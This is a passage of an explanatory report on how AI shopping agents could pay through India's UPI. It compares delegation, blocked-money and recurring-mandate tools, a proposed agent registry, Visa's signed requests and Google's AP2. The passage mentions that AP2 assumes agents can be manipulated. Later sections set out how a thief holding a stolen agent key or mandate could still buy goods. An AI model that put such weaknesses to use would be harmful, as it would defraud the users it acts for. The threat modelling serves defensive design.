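When an agent's payment goes through, the banks know which merchant received the money, that the payment came from a profile the customer had linked, that the delegation was still active and that the amount was within the limits. They also know the payment was delegated, because such payments carry purpose code 87, according to Oracle's *1.1.8 UPI Circle*.

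Dubey expects users to dispute whether a payment was authorised, whether it exceeded the delegation and whether it reflected what they intended. The banks' records could settle much of the first two questions, but they can't show whether the agent bought what the customer wanted, because UPI Circle's messages contain neither the customer's instruction to the agent nor the order it placed.

Republic World's *Government Reportedly Plans to Introduce Agentic AI-Powered Payments on UPI*, which carries the Reuters report of 1 September 2026, describes an AI agent as one possible secondary user in UPI Circle and lists spending limits, audit trails and identity checks among the protocol's planned features. UPI Circle already has a version of all three. The new protocol would have to improve on UPI Circle's versions in at least four ways.

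It would have to identify the agent as well as the profile. The banks would then know which company's software had paid, and perhaps which version. They could block a faulty agent without cutting off everyone who uses the same service. The proposed registry is meant to help with this.

It would also need to let banks rely on one another's vetting. Under circular 201-B, each secondary PSP bank investigates the software it connects. Kawale's sources want agents to work across UPI without separate trust arrangements between individual companies. If every bank had to repeat the investigation, a small developer might find only one bank willing to do it.

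A third need is more precise permissions. The Reuters sources expect customers to set rules for when an agent pays and how much, but the published summaries of UPI Circle describe only limits on amounts. Adding a weekly budget or a list of approved grocers would be a fairly small change, because banks already see the date and payee of each payment. The shop or the agent's maker would still have to enforce any limits on what the agent buys.

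Finally, the protocol would have to handle purchases whose price is not known when the agent orders. UPI Circle gives the agent permission to spend but sets no money aside, so a grocer who weighs the vegetables before charging cannot be sure the account will still cover the bill.

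## Reserving money and approving payments in advance

Reserve Pay gives the grocer that certainty by setting the money aside first. The customer approves a sum once, the bank blocks it in the customer's account, and the merchant takes several payments from that sum as it makes deliveries. The customer regains the use of any money the merchant doesn't claim.

The RBI announced the feature in December 2022 under the name "single block multiple debits". UPI could already block money for one debit, and investors used this for more than half of their applications for newly issued shares, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Statement on Developmental and Regulatory Policies* (2022). The RBI expected the new version to help with hotel bookings, share trading and online shopping, because merchants could count on being paid and the money would stay in the customer's account until delivery. In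 October 2025 NPCI extended the feature to credit cards and credit lines under the name UPI Reserve Pay. It is meant for repeat purchases in shopping, food delivery and taxi apps, according to FinTech BizNews' *New Gen Digital Payment Initiatives Unveiled* (2025).

### From the block to the last debit

In a grocery app, Reserve Pay works roughly as follows, according to Cashfree's documentation for merchants and Pine Labs' *UPI Reserve Pay*:

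1. The customer chooses Reserve Pay in the shop's app. The shop's payment company sets up a mandate with the amount to block and the number of days it will last.
2. The customer approves the mandate in a UPI app with the PIN, and the bank blocks the money.
3. For each order, the shop requests a debit for the exact price. The customer doesn't enter the PIN again.
4. The debit succeeds if enough of the block is left.
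5. The mandate ends when the shop has used up the whole sum, the period runs out or the customer cancels. The bank then releases the remainder.

An agent's only task is to place the order, between steps 2 and 3. It needs neither the PIN nor the registered phone, because the shop starts the debit. It also doesn't need its own UPI connection, which UPI Circle would require. The bank presumably can't tell whether the customer or an agent placed the order.

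Pine Labs, Cashfree and Razorpay's *UPI Reserve Pay* all give a cap of ₹10,000 for up to 90 days, as the Reuters sources do. Cashfree adds that the cap can be higher for share trading.

Many customers can't use the feature yet. Razorpay lists four UPI apps that support it (BHIM, INDMoney, Navi and Paytm) and eight banks that offer it on savings accounts. Pine Labs' *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs* lists Google Pay and PhonePe, the two largest apps, as "coming soon". It also lists nine supported merchant categories by code, including grocers, pharmacies, taxis and online marketplaces.

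None of these documents explains how the later debits meet the RBI's two-factor requirement, though the RBI probably has an answer, since it created the feature. The exemption for recurring payments normally requires a day's notice before each debit. Pine Labs says Reserve Pay needs no such notice, because it is an extension of a one-time mandate and the money is already blocked. Perhaps the PIN in step 2 counts as authentication for the whole ₹10,000, and the later debits only collect what the customer has approved.

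### ₹1,850 of groceries a week

Suppose a customer blocks the full ₹10,000 with a grocery app, and an agent orders ₹1,850 of groceries that day and every week after. The fifth order, on day 29, brings the total to ₹9,250 and leaves ₹750, so the sixth, on day 36, fails with 54 days left on the block.

For the block to cover 13 weekly orders in 90 days, the customer could spend no more than about ₹769 a week. Continuing to buy ₹1,850 of groceries a week would require a block of ₹24,050, well over twice the current maximum. The 90-day period is therefore of little use to a household that spends this much, and raising the maximum would help it more than extending the period.

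The remaining ₹750 can also be a nuisance, because it stays blocked until day 90 unless the customer or the shop acts. Pine Labs warns that many banks allow only one active block per customer. At such a bank, the customer may have to cancel the old block before creating a new one. Under NPCI's *Brand Guideline* for Reserve Pay, customers can also change the amount and end date of an existing block. Either way, the customer has to change or replace the block after about five weeks.

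According to Cashfree, a refund doesn't restore the limit on the block. If the second delivery arrives spoiled and the shop refunds all ₹1,850, the money returns to the account as an ordinary UPI refund. The sixth order still fails, although the shop has kept only ₹7,400.

None of the three companies mentions a limit per debit or per week. An agent that misread "one crate" as "ten crates" could use up the whole block on the first day. NPCI requires a push notification after every debit, so the customer would learn of the mistake quickly, but only after the money had left the account.

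The sources also disagree about how a customer cancels a block. NPCI's guideline shows customers removing it in either the merchant's app or their UPI app, and Cashfree agrees that they can cancel in the UPI app. Pine Labs says the UPI app has no such option and the customer must ask the merchant. It may be describing apps that do not yet follow NPCI's design. Cashfree adds that whether a block can be irrevocable depends on the type of merchant.

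### One block, one merchant

The customer chooses the merchant when creating the block. The RBI's 2022 statement describes a mandate "against a merchant", and NPCI's guideline describes the user reserving money "with a merchant". Cashfree describes customers setting a separate limit with each merchant. No published document describes a block that an agent could spend at any merchant.

However, a "merchant" can be a large platform. In one of Razorpay's examples, an online marketplace blocks the value of a whole basket and pays the sellers as they ship their goods. With such a block, an agent could choose among the marketplace's sellers but could not buy from a cheaper shop elsewhere.

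*FinTales March 2026* (2026), from the Indian technology law firm Ikigai Law, suggests that Reserve Pay could release the money automatically once conditions such as a price threshold are met. The payment companies' documentation describes no setting for this. A mandate specifies an amount, a period and a merchant, and the merchant decides when to request the money. The agent would have to watch the price itself and place the order when the price reaches the threshold.

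### One-time mandates

A one-time mandate allows only one debit. Setu, a payments technology company, offers a version that reserves up to ₹100,000, or ₹500,000 for share dealing. The merchant can take all or part of the sum, and the bank releases the rest, so no refund is needed.

With this kind of mandate, a grocer could block ₹2,000 for an order, weigh the vegetables, take ₹1,910 and leave the other ₹90 to the customer. But the customer has to approve each mandate, so an agent could prepare a purchase but not complete it alone. Someone who wants to check every order might prefer this. The cap is also ten times that of Reserve Pay.

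### The e-mandate framework of April 2026

Recurring mandates, called AutoPay on UPI, let a merchant collect payments repeatedly without blocking any money. The rules are in the Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), which also covers cards and prepaid products. It took effect on 21 April 2026 and replaced eight earlier circulars. The Reserve Bank's *RBI issues consolidated directions on Digital Payments* (2026) describes the changes as minor.

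To register a mandate, the customer must pass an additional factor of authentication, which on UPI usually means entering the PIN. The first payment also needs this authentication, though the customer can authenticate both together. Every mandate has a validity period. The amount can be fixed or variable, and if it is variable, the bank must let the customer set a maximum for each payment.

Later payments of up to ₹15,000 each need no further authentication. The limit is ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. The customer has to authenticate again for payments above these limits.

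The customer's bank must send a notice at least 24 hours before a debit, with the merchant's name, the amount, the date and time, and the reason. The customer can then opt out of that payment or of the whole mandate. Only automatic top-ups for road toll tags and the national transport card are exempt from the advance notice. The bank must also send a notice after each payment.

Advance notice protects a customer from a surprise bill, but it makes shopping awkward. If an agent notices on Tuesday morning that the detergent has run out, it could not pay for more under the mandate until Wednesday morning. It would also have to fix the items and price a day ahead, so it would miss a sale that ends that night. The weighed vegetables are a problem again because the grocer doesn't know the exact amount when the notice goes out.

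Opting out, changing a mandate and withdrawing one also require authentication. An agent therefore can't cancel a payment for the customer, even if it discovers a mistake before the customer does.

The framework's section on "transaction limits and velocity check" does not limit the number of payments or their total, so a weekly mandate with a ₹15,000 maximum could take ₹780,000 from a customer in a year. The framework also exempts payments under a mandate from any other limits the customer has set. If a customer lowered the account's general UPI limit to ₹1,000, an approved debit of ₹12,000 would apparently still go through. A stop switch proposed by the RBI would override existing controls, according to Hindustan Times' *RBI plans 1-hour delay on UPI transactions above ₹10,000*, but its effect on mandates is unclear.

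Approval in advance also depends on the customer knowing what they have approved. Ikigai Law reports that the RBI asked NPCI to look into rising complaints about AutoPay, including wrong deductions, trouble cancelling and mandates users had not meant to create. These complaints concern subscriptions, where the customer at least knows the company and roughly what it charges.

### The three tools compared

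| | UPI Circle (delegation) | Reserve Pay (blocked money) | Recurring mandate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the merchant? | The agent, among merchants in India | The user, when creating the block | The user, when registering the mandate |
| Who chooses the amount? | The agent, up to ₹5,000 per payment | The agent through its order, within the block | The user if fixed; otherwise the merchant's bill, up to the user's maximum |
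| Who chooses the time? | The agent | The agent orders and the merchant debits, within 90 days | The agreed schedule, with 24 hours' notice |
| When does the user authenticate? | When linking the agent | When creating the block | At registration and the first payment, then only above the limit |
| Does the bank set money aside? | No | Yes | No |
| What is the most the user can lose? | ₹15,000 a month per agent until the user revokes it | ₹10,000 per block | The maximum at every debit until the mandate ends |
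| How does permission end? | The user revokes it, or six months pass without use | The money runs out, the period ends or the user cancels | The period ends or the user withdraws it |

Reserve Pay is probably the safest of the three for a customer who worries mainly about losing money. The customer can't lose more than the blocked amount, and any money lost would go to a merchant they picked. The blocked money stays in the customer's account, and Cashfree points out that it can earn interest there. UPI Circle gives the agent by far the most freedom.

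### Three tools and one instruction

Consider a simplified version of Sakhuja's example: "Buy household items from the cheapest reliable seller, and spend at most ₹3,000 a week."

UPI Circle lets the agent compare shops and pay whichever is cheapest, but its monthly limit can't enforce the weekly budget.

With Reserve Pay, the customer can enforce the weekly budget by blocking ₹3,000 for seven days. The customer then has to enter the PIN every week, and the agent can buy from only one merchant. To let it compare three grocers, the customer would need three blocks of ₹3,000, if the bank allows them. That ties up ₹9,000, and the agent could spend all of it in a week. A single ₹10,000 block needs the PIN less often but has no weekly limit.

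A recurring mandate comes closest to enforcing the budget. *What`s New in UPI* (Khurana, 2025) lists weekly payments among AutoPay's intervals, so a customer could register a variable weekly mandate with a maximum of ₹3,000 and authenticate only once. But each mandate covers a single merchant, and if AutoPay takes only one payment per interval, as Khurana's description suggests, the agent can't buy milk on Monday and soap on Thursday. Separate ₹3,000 mandates with three grocers would again let the agent spend ₹9,000 a week.

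None of the three can restrict the agent to household items. Ikigai Law raises the possibility of limits by merchant category, which would be feasible because merchants already have category codes. A rule that allowed only grocers and pharmacies would stop the agent from paying a jeweller, but not from buying expensive chocolates at a supermarket. A list of approved sellers could enforce "reliable". "Cheapest" is harder to enforce because the bank sees only one price, not the offers the agent turned down, so the customer has to trust the agent to choose the cheapest offer.

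The missing permission would let an agent spend one weekly budget across several approved shops. If the new protocol does draw on both UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, an obvious way to combine them would be a single block of reserved money that the agent can spend at any of those shops.

But a shared block would weaken the guarantee that makes Reserve Pay attractive to merchants. Suppose the agent has ₹3,000 and orders ₹1,700 of groceries from one shop, then ₹1,600 from another before the first has delivered. Whichever shop debits second will find too little money left. To prevent this, the system would have to set aside part of the block for each order when the agent places it, much as a one-time mandate does, and refuse the second order. There is no report on whether NPCI plans to do this.

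## Registering agents and proving who they act for

Even if a weekly budget worked across several shops, banks would not know whose software was spending it. UPI Circle identifies the customer's profile on a service, and Reserve Pay and recurring mandates involve only the customer and the merchant. As part of the new protocol, NPCI reportedly plans a national registry to identify agents.

### The reported registry

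NPCI would vet and monitor agents, according to The New Indian Express. Kawale reported in July that possible sources of agents include two agent platforms, Hermes and OpenClaw.

No report explains who may register an agent, what tests it must pass or what happens if it fails. The table shows how the registry might work from application to removal. Nobody has reported the steps marked "inferred", but such a registry would probably need them.

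| Step | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's maker applies to NPCI, directly or through a PSP bank | Inferred |
| NPCI vets the agent and enters it in the registry | Reported; criteria unknown |
| NPCI records a cryptographic key for the agent | Inferred |
| The user authorises the agent and sets limits | Reported; the method is unknown but may resemble UPI Circle's |
| The agent signs each payment request | Inferred |
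| NPCI confirms that the request is genuine | Reported; that it would use the registry for this is inferred |
| NPCI logs the payment but not the goods | Reported |
| NPCI monitors registered agents | Reported; method unknown |
| NPCI suspends or removes an agent that misbehaves | Inferred |
| NPCI extends the registry to cards, bills and other payments | Reported as a later stage |

The registry's security depends heavily on the inferred steps. If an agent only had to state its registered name, any other program could state the same name, so the agent needs a way to prove that the name belongs to it.

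### Four things to prove

Suppose an agent pays a grocer ₹900. A payment network might want proof of four things:

- **Identity:** which agent made the request.
- **Operator:** which person or company runs that agent and answers for it.
- **Authority:** that this user allowed this agent to make such payments.
- **Match:** that these groceries are what the user asked for.

A registry can establish who operates an agent if NPCI checks applicants properly, and which agent is making a request if the agent also signs its requests. It can't establish the agent's authority to act for a user, because a list of approved agents doesn't record what each user has permitted. On UPI, the mandate behind a UPI Circle delegation already records much of that permission.

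The match is the hardest to prove, since it requires a record of the user's instruction and a record of the order.

### Visa's signed requests

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals mainly with the agent's identity and operator. Visa developed it with Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, so that merchants could tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, Cloudflare's account of the work, explains the mechanism.

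The agent's developer has a pair of cryptographic keys, one private and one public. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to create one. The developer registers with Visa, which publishes the public key in a directory.

When the agent visits a shop's website, its request includes a signature, the ID of the key, a creation time and an expiry time. It also includes a nonce (a value the agent uses only once) and a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Cloudflare can then run seven checks for the merchant:

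1. It confirms that the request contains a signature and the data needed to check it.
2. It finds the public key, either in its own stored copies or in the directory.
3. It checks that the signature has not expired.
4. It checks that nobody has recently used the same nonce.
5. It checks that the tag is valid.
6. It reconstructs the text that the agent should have signed.
7. It verifies the signature with the public key.

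An attacker who resends a copied request fails at step 4. An attacker who changes the page address in the request fails at step 7 because the signature no longer matches.

According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, a valid signature shows that the request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. The cryptography supports the claims that the request is authentic and unaltered, but whether the source is trustworthy depends on how carefully Visa approved the agent. In India, it would depend on NPCI's vetting.

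The signature also proves little about the purchase. In Lohe and Allen's example, an agent browsing a catalogue signs the site's address and the page, but no items or prices. VentureBeat reports that requests can also carry payment details and show whether the user has an account with the merchant. In PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe*, Visa's Rubail Birwadker described a further link between the authenticated user, the agent, its payment credential and the limits of its authority. That link would show what the agent was authorised to do, but not whether it chose the right goods.

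### AP2's signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. AP2 goes further than Visa's protocol by recording what the user wanted as well as who is asking.

The first version of AP2 had separate Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates. The current version, described in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has only two types, a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Either can be "open", setting conditions for a future purchase, or "closed", approving one finished order. AP2 uses "mandate" more broadly than UPI does, since even a purchase that the user approves on the spot produces closed mandates.

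AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent attackers from manipulating an agent, so the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code must do all the checking, and the user must approve mandates on a "Trusted Surface", a screen that no language model controls.

### One pair of shoes, step by step

The documentation's worked example is a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in women's size 9. The user will pay up to $200 and the shop charges $199. AP2's *Flow Examples* gives the sequence for a user who is absent when the agent buys:

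1. The user describes the task and the agent drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate names the sneakers, a quantity of one and the shop. The Payment Mandate sets the $200 maximum, names the same shop and refers to the Checkout Mandate. Both contain the agent's public key and expire after an hour.
2. The Trusted Surface shows the mandates to the user, who authenticates, for example with a fingerprint. The Trusted Surface signs the mandates and the user leaves.
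3. The agent fills a cart. The shop returns a checkout with its own signature, listing one pair at $199, standard shipping and 30-day returns.
4. The agent creates a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate and signs both with its private key. Each contains a hash of the shop's checkout, a short code computed from the text. If anyone changes the checkout, the hash no longer fits.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the "Credential Provider", such as the company behind the user's digital wallet. This company checks the signatures, the shop and the price, then issues a token for the payment.
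6. The agent sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the hash fits the current cart and that the item and quantity meet the user's conditions. It then starts the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the Payment Mandate belongs to this checkout and processes the payment.
8. The processor and the shop each return a signed receipt.

If the shop charged $205, the Credential Provider would refuse at step 5. If the agent put two pairs in the cart, or the same shoe in another colour, the shop would have to refuse at step 6. The shop or the Credential Provider can also ask the user to return and approve the finished order.

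The Credential Provider learns the price and the shop but not the item. Only the shop needs to see both the item and the user's conditions for it. In a dispute, the hash lets an investigator confirm that the two sets of records concern the same order.

The strength of the proof depends on whose key signs the open mandates in step 2. AP2 allows the user's own key or the key of a trusted agent provider, the company behind the agent. The worked example labels the key "agent-provider-key-1", so it apparently uses the company's. A bank would then be relying on the company's statement that the user had consented, which is weaker evidence if the dispute is with that company.

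AP2 also needs something like a registry, because a shop or bank must know which agent providers to trust. According to the documentation for AP2's first version, each participant would keep its own list of approved agents by hand. NPCI's registry could replace many such lists with one.

### AP2 and a weekly grocery budget

An AP2 Payment Mandate could provide the permission that UPI's existing tools lack. A user could let an agent pay any of three grocers on demand, up to a total of ₹3,000, under a mandate that expires after seven days. The agent could buy milk from one grocer on Monday and soap from another on Thursday, and both purchases would count towards the ₹3,000. The user would need to approve a new mandate each week. Someone would also have to track the total spent, and on UPI the issuer bank would be the most natural choice.

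Limiting which goods an agent can buy is more difficult. AP2's item condition lists particular products and quantities, and an order must match the whole list, so one Checkout Mandate can't cover buying milk on Monday and soap on Thursday. The current version also has no condition for "household items" or "cheapest", though developers can define new conditions.

The AP2 documentation gives a UPI ID as an example of a payment instrument but still lists UPI support on its roadmap. No report says that NPCI intends to use AP2.

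### Efforts to recognise agents across networks

On 10 September 2026, the day NPCI had planned to launch its protocol, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa (2026) announced a joint "Know-Your-Agent" framework. The name adapts "know your customer", the identity checks that banks carry out on account holders. The companies want to trace each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation. They also want to agree on common security and behaviour requirements and monitor agents continuously. Each network will keep its own verification process and make its own decisions, so Mastercard might not accept an agent that Visa recognises. The announcement describes an early collaboration and contains no technical rules.

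Mastercard already has a specification, Verifiable Intent, that records the user's authorisation and gives each party only the information it needs. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports that the specification is designed to work with AP2.

China's Payment & Clearing Association, an industry body that the central bank supervises, has issued guidelines for payments by agents. NDTV Profit reports that they cover identification, security and risk management. The Chinese card network UnionPay (2026) announced its own framework, the Agentic Payment Open Protocol, after a test in which an AI assistant booked a taxi in Hong Kong. The framework covers registering agents, changing their details and removing them. It also covers registering and verifying the user's intent, which the reports on NPCI's registry don't mention. UnionPay says the framework defines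 each party's responsibilities but doesn't list them in its announcement.

### Agents that users run themselves

OpenClaw is a difficult case for any registry because people can run it on their own computers and change its code. Even if NPCI vetted the public version, users could alter their own copies afterwards. The copies also couldn't all share one private key, because anyone who downloaded the software could extract the key and sign as "OpenClaw".

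One solution is to treat the user as the operator. The Know-Your-Agent proposal allows an agent to be traced to a cardholder, and on UPI the bank already knows its account holder. Each copy of the agent could create its own key, which the customer would link to their account. This would establish who is responsible for the agent, but not whether it is safe.

AP2 suggests how such an agent might pay anyway. If a separate UPI app acted as the Trusted Surface and the user signed with their own key, the banks could check for themselves that the user had consented and that the payment was within the limits, without having to trust OpenClaw. NPCI might reasonably set lower limits for agents it can't vet, or exclude them at first. Excluding them would be simpler, but some users would probably go back to giving their agents a PIN.

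### When the model changes

Suppose NPCI vets a shopping agent in March and its maker replaces the underlying AI model in June. The signature remains valid because the maker still holds the same key, but the agent may now interpret "one crate" differently or choose other sellers.

A small company that builds an agent on a model from OpenAI or Google may not control when the provider updates the model. New instructions or a new connection to a shop can also change the agent's behaviour, even if the model stays the same.

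NPCI could require a new test after every change, but makers would have to delay improvements, including safety fixes. It could instead require a new test only when makers replace the model or give the agent new powers, and let them report minor changes. The registry would need to record versions so that NPCI could link a rise in complaints to the update that preceded it. The continuous monitoring in the Know-Your-Agent proposal would also help find bad updates, but only after some users had received them.

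It is also unclear whether the user's permission should carry over after the agent is updated. A customer who linked the agent in March agreed to software that has since changed. Asking for the PIN after every update would be tiresome, but requiring a notice after a major one seems modest.

### One operator with millions of copies

A registry entry for ChatGPT would identify OpenAI, but millions of users might each have an agent operating under that entry. If one user's agent malfunctioned and placed 40 orders in a day while the operator's other agents made two million normal payments, the 40 orders would not stand out in the operator's total. NPCI or the banks would therefore have to monitor individual agents as well as the operator.

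If all users' agents shared one key, NPCI would have to block every agent to stop a faulty one. A separate key for each user's agent would let NPCI block only that agent, but a central directory of every key could become very large.

The registry could list only the operator, which would vouch for its users' agents. AP2 offers another way to identify each agent. Its open mandates contain the agent's public key, so the user's approval applies to whatever agent holds the matching private key. This distinguishes one user's agent from another's only if the operator gives them different keys. In either design, NPCI would need the power to suspend the whole operator, since a bad update can affect all of its agents at once.

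### A stolen credential

A copied request under Visa's protocol is of little use to a thief because its nonce works only once. But a thief who obtains the private key can create new requests with new nonces, and they will pass all seven checks until somebody withdraws the key. Removing the matching public key from Visa's directory may not stop the thief immediately, because Cloudflare keeps copies of keys it has already retrieved, and those also have to expire or be cleared.

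In AP2, a stolen Payment Mandate can't be used for a different order, because it refers to the original checkout. The conditions still apply if a thief has both the agent's private key and the user's open mandates. In the shoe example, the thief could buy one pair of gold sneakers from one shop, for up to $200, within the hour.

That may be enough for a thief who wants the shoes, because none of the conditions in AP2's current version restricts the delivery address. Unless the shop checks the address, the thief could have them sent elsewhere. The same gap would matter for groceries bought through UPI, where the payment message shows who received the money but not where the goods went.

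A central registry could help by publishing suspensions, which every bank would check before the next payment. But if NPCI let banks store copies of the registry, as Cloudflare stores keys, it would need to limit how long banks could use each copy. If banks had to consult the registry for each payment instead, an outage could stop every agent from paying.

### What NPCI gains and loses by not seeing the basket

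If NPCI received a list of everything that agents bought, it could build a detailed record of people's medicines, diets and reading. Keeping that information out of the payment system is a substantial benefit, but it doesn't make purchases fully private. NPCI can already see that someone paid a particular pharmacy ₹640 and when. Its logs would probably also show which agents a person uses, which is new information.

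NPCI can't tell when an agent buys the wrong thing within its limits. Monitoring amounts would reveal some mistakes, such as a grocery bill five times the usual size, but not a bad choice at an ordinary price.

*SETU* (2026), a concept paper from IIT Madras and CDAC for a national system of digital proofs, proposes a more interventionist network that would tie each action by an agent to a verified identity and a stated purpose, and block requests that broke the rules. (The paper is unrelated to the payments company Setu.) The network would hold hashes and timestamps rather than personal data, but assessing an agent's purpose would still require more information about each request than NPCI would reportedly have.

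AP2's hash offers a compromise. The shop could sign the basket and the payment message could carry only the hash, so NPCI would keep a code that doesn't reveal the groceries. If the customer later complained, the shop or the agent would produce the basket, and the hash would confirm that nobody had altered it since the payment. Someone might still guess a small basket by computing the hashes of many likely orders, so AP2 requires a random element in the shop's signature, which makes identical baskets produce different hashes.

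This would not prevent a wrong purchase, because AP2 relies on the shop to check the goods against the user's conditions, and a shop that wants the sale has a reason to be careless. But in a dispute, there would be signed evidence that the shop

had failed to check properly. One of Kawale's sources expected the protocol to ensure that agents follow instructions, and a scheme like this could do so without revealing to NPCI what was bought.

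The hash seems a better choice than sending NPCI every basket. Its main drawback is the work for merchants. A large grocery app could add signed checkouts without much trouble, but a small shop that accepts UPI through a printed QR code has no digital basket to sign. Agents will probably begin with apps, so NPCI could start there.

### The RBI's cyber rules of November 2026

The registry would itself be an attractive target, because anyone who altered it could make a malicious agent look approved. On 5 November 2026 the RBI issued consolidated cyber security directions for payment system operators that are not banks, including NPCI. They took effect immediately for large and medium operators, and NPCI is presumably a large one. According to Kawale (2026), in *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment system operators*, an operator must:

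- file an independent system audit every year, within two months of the end of its financial year, and fix any open findings within three months
- obtain the source code of critical applications that it buys from outside suppliers, or arrange for a third party to hold the code
- get a certificate from the developer of any application whose code it doesn't own, stating that it has no vulnerabilities, malware or hidden channels, and a new certificate after every change
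- apply patches for well-known attacks immediately
- report cyberattacks, outages of critical systems and certain other incidents to the RBI within six hours of detecting them

Auditors must also report any departure from the process the operator described when applying for authorisation. If NPCI added an agent check to UPI payments, the RBI would probably expect an updated description first.

The directions also keep a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours after a customer changes their registered mobile number or email address. If this period applies to linking an agent, it could slow down a thief who takes over an account to link one.

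Kawale's report mentions no rule specifically for AI agents. The source code and certificate requirements apply to software that NPCI uses, such as a registry it buys from a supplier, not to agents that customers choose. However, payment operators must also ensure that unregulated companies in their ecosystem follow the directions, "subject to mutual agreement", so NPCI could make compliance a condition of registration.

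The certificate would be hard to apply to agents because a developer would have to declare a shopping agent free of vulnerabilities, and AP2's designers assume that every agent remains open to manipulation. An honest developer could describe the tests and the known weaknesses but probably couldn't sign that declaration.

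## Agentic payments tried in India and the case for one standard

Agents can't register with NPCI yet, but payment companies in India have been testing purchases by AI agents since October 2025. None has published how many people took part, how many payments failed or how often an agent bought the wrong thing, so the trials show that the technology can work but not how reliable it is.

### Shopping through ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

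NPCI, OpenAI and the payments company Razorpay announced a pilot for shopping inside ChatGPT on 9 October 2025, the day after NPCI extended UPI Circle to software. Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank were the banking partners, and the online grocer BigBasket was among the first merchants. Razorpay (2025) gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to order the ingredients for a Thai vegetable curry for four. The agent searches BigBasket's catalogue, offers a choice of products and places the order after "a single confirmation".

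Accounts differ on what the user must do to pay. Business Today (2025) reported that an agent could complete a payment only after the user's explicit approval. In a blog post quoted in PYMNTS's *Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI Test Agentic Payments in India*, Razorpay promised that people could ask for their usual groceries and never type a PIN or a one-time code. Both accounts can be true if the user approves the basket in the chat and an earlier mandate covers the payment.

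If a person still approved each purchase, the pilot did not involve agentic payments in the strict sense. Razorpay mentioned agents that pay autonomously only as a future possibility. The companies wanted the pilot to help them evaluate that possibility, according to the Reuters report *NPCI, RazorPay roll out pilot for ChatGPT Agentic AI-powered UPI payments* in Deccan Herald.

The pilot used both UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, but the companies did not say which system handled payment for a BigBasket order. This matters because Reserve Pay would limit ChatGPT to paying BigBasket, while UPI Circle would let it pay any merchant in India. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UPI Meets ChatGPT in India's Agentic Payments Pilot* reports that Razorpay also demonstrated mobile top-ups through an assistant in the app of Vi, a phone operator.

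Razorpay ran the pilot as a private beta, which usually means only invited users can join. No wider rollout had followed by late June 2026, according to The Next Web's *India's payments chief says AI will drive UPI* (2026).

NPCI's demonstration with Google's Gemini was in the same month. NPCI presented it as an "IoT payment", so it probably used the new extension of UPI Circle. According to FF News, a payment could be started by a spoken or typed command, a routine set up by the user, or a "contextual trigger", which presumably means an event such as the milk running out. With a routine or a trigger, a payment could be made without anyone approving it at the time. It is unclear whether NPCI demonstrated a routine or a trigger, or only a command, and the published account doesn't name a bank or merchant.

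In February 2026 Razorpay and NPCI launched a similar pilot on Anthropic's Claude, again for a limited number of users. It covers the food delivery apps Zomato and Swiggy and the grocery app Zepto, and runs on Reserve Pay, so users don't enter the PIN for each order. *Razorpay, NPCI launch Agentic Payments on Anthropic's Claude* (Das, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks for office snacks from a particular restaurant, and Claude offers options, confirms the selection and pays in the same chat.

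Another user asks for "dinner for two under ₹1,000", and Claude picks options on Swiggy that suit the user's tastes and past behaviour. Reserve Pay would not enforce the ₹1,000 limit. If the user had set aside ₹5,000 with Swiggy, a ₹1,400 dinner would still go through, so staying within budget would depend on Claude and on the user checking the order.

### Mastercard's demonstration

Razorpay and NPCI launched the Claude pilot at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. At the same summit, Mastercard completed what it calls a "fully authenticated agentic commerce transaction" on its card network. Reports differ on the month of Mastercard's first such payment in India, but Mastercard announced it on 17 February 2026, according to its *Press Releases*.

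Axis Bank and RBL Bank issued the cards. Four payment companies (Cashfree, Juspay, PayU and Razorpay) processed purchases from Swiggy, its grocery service Instamart, Vi and the beauty retailer Tira, according to Hindustan Times' *AI agents start shopping* (2026). The payments followed Mastercard's Agent Pay framework and used tokens in place of the real card numbers. In Biometric Update's *Mastercard brings agentic commerce vision to India*, Gautam Aggarwal, who runs Mastercard's business in the region, also mentions passkeys, which users typically unlock with a fingerprint or a face scan.

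AI News' *Mastercard's AI payment demo points to agent-led commerce* (2026) describes a controlled demonstration in which an agent found a product, assessed the website and paid with stored card details, without the user opening an app or typing in a card number. The description leaves unclear whether the user approved the particular purchase, for example with a passkey, or had only given permission in advance. Mastercard's executives told reporters that a wider rollout would depend on regulatory approval.

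The news site Parameter describes a Mastercard test in India that used real cards but simulated merchants. The article mentions trials planned for early 2026, so it probably describes an earlier test, and it is unclear whether the merchants at the summit were also simulated. Aggarwal said at the summit that a rollout could be quick if regulators treated agents' payments as an extension of existing methods such as tokens and passkeys.

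### Pine Labs' P3P, step by step

Pine Labs launched the Pine Labs Payment Protocol (P3P) on 11 June 2026 for payments that happen while the user is away. In a press release carried in FinTech BizNews' *Pine Labs Launches P3P* (2026), the company calls it the first system in India to let an agent complete a UPI payment without human authentication. Whether it was first depends on what counts as authentication, because the Claude pilot had already removed the PIN from individual purchases, though the customer was still there to talk to Claude.

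The first company to use P3P was Gullak, an app for saving in digital gold. A Gullak customer can set a rule such as "buy ₹500 of gold if the price drops below ₹16,000 a gram", which would buy about 0.03 grams. Pine Labs' guide for developers uses a different example, a weather forecast that costs ₹100. Applied to the gold, its steps would be roughly these:

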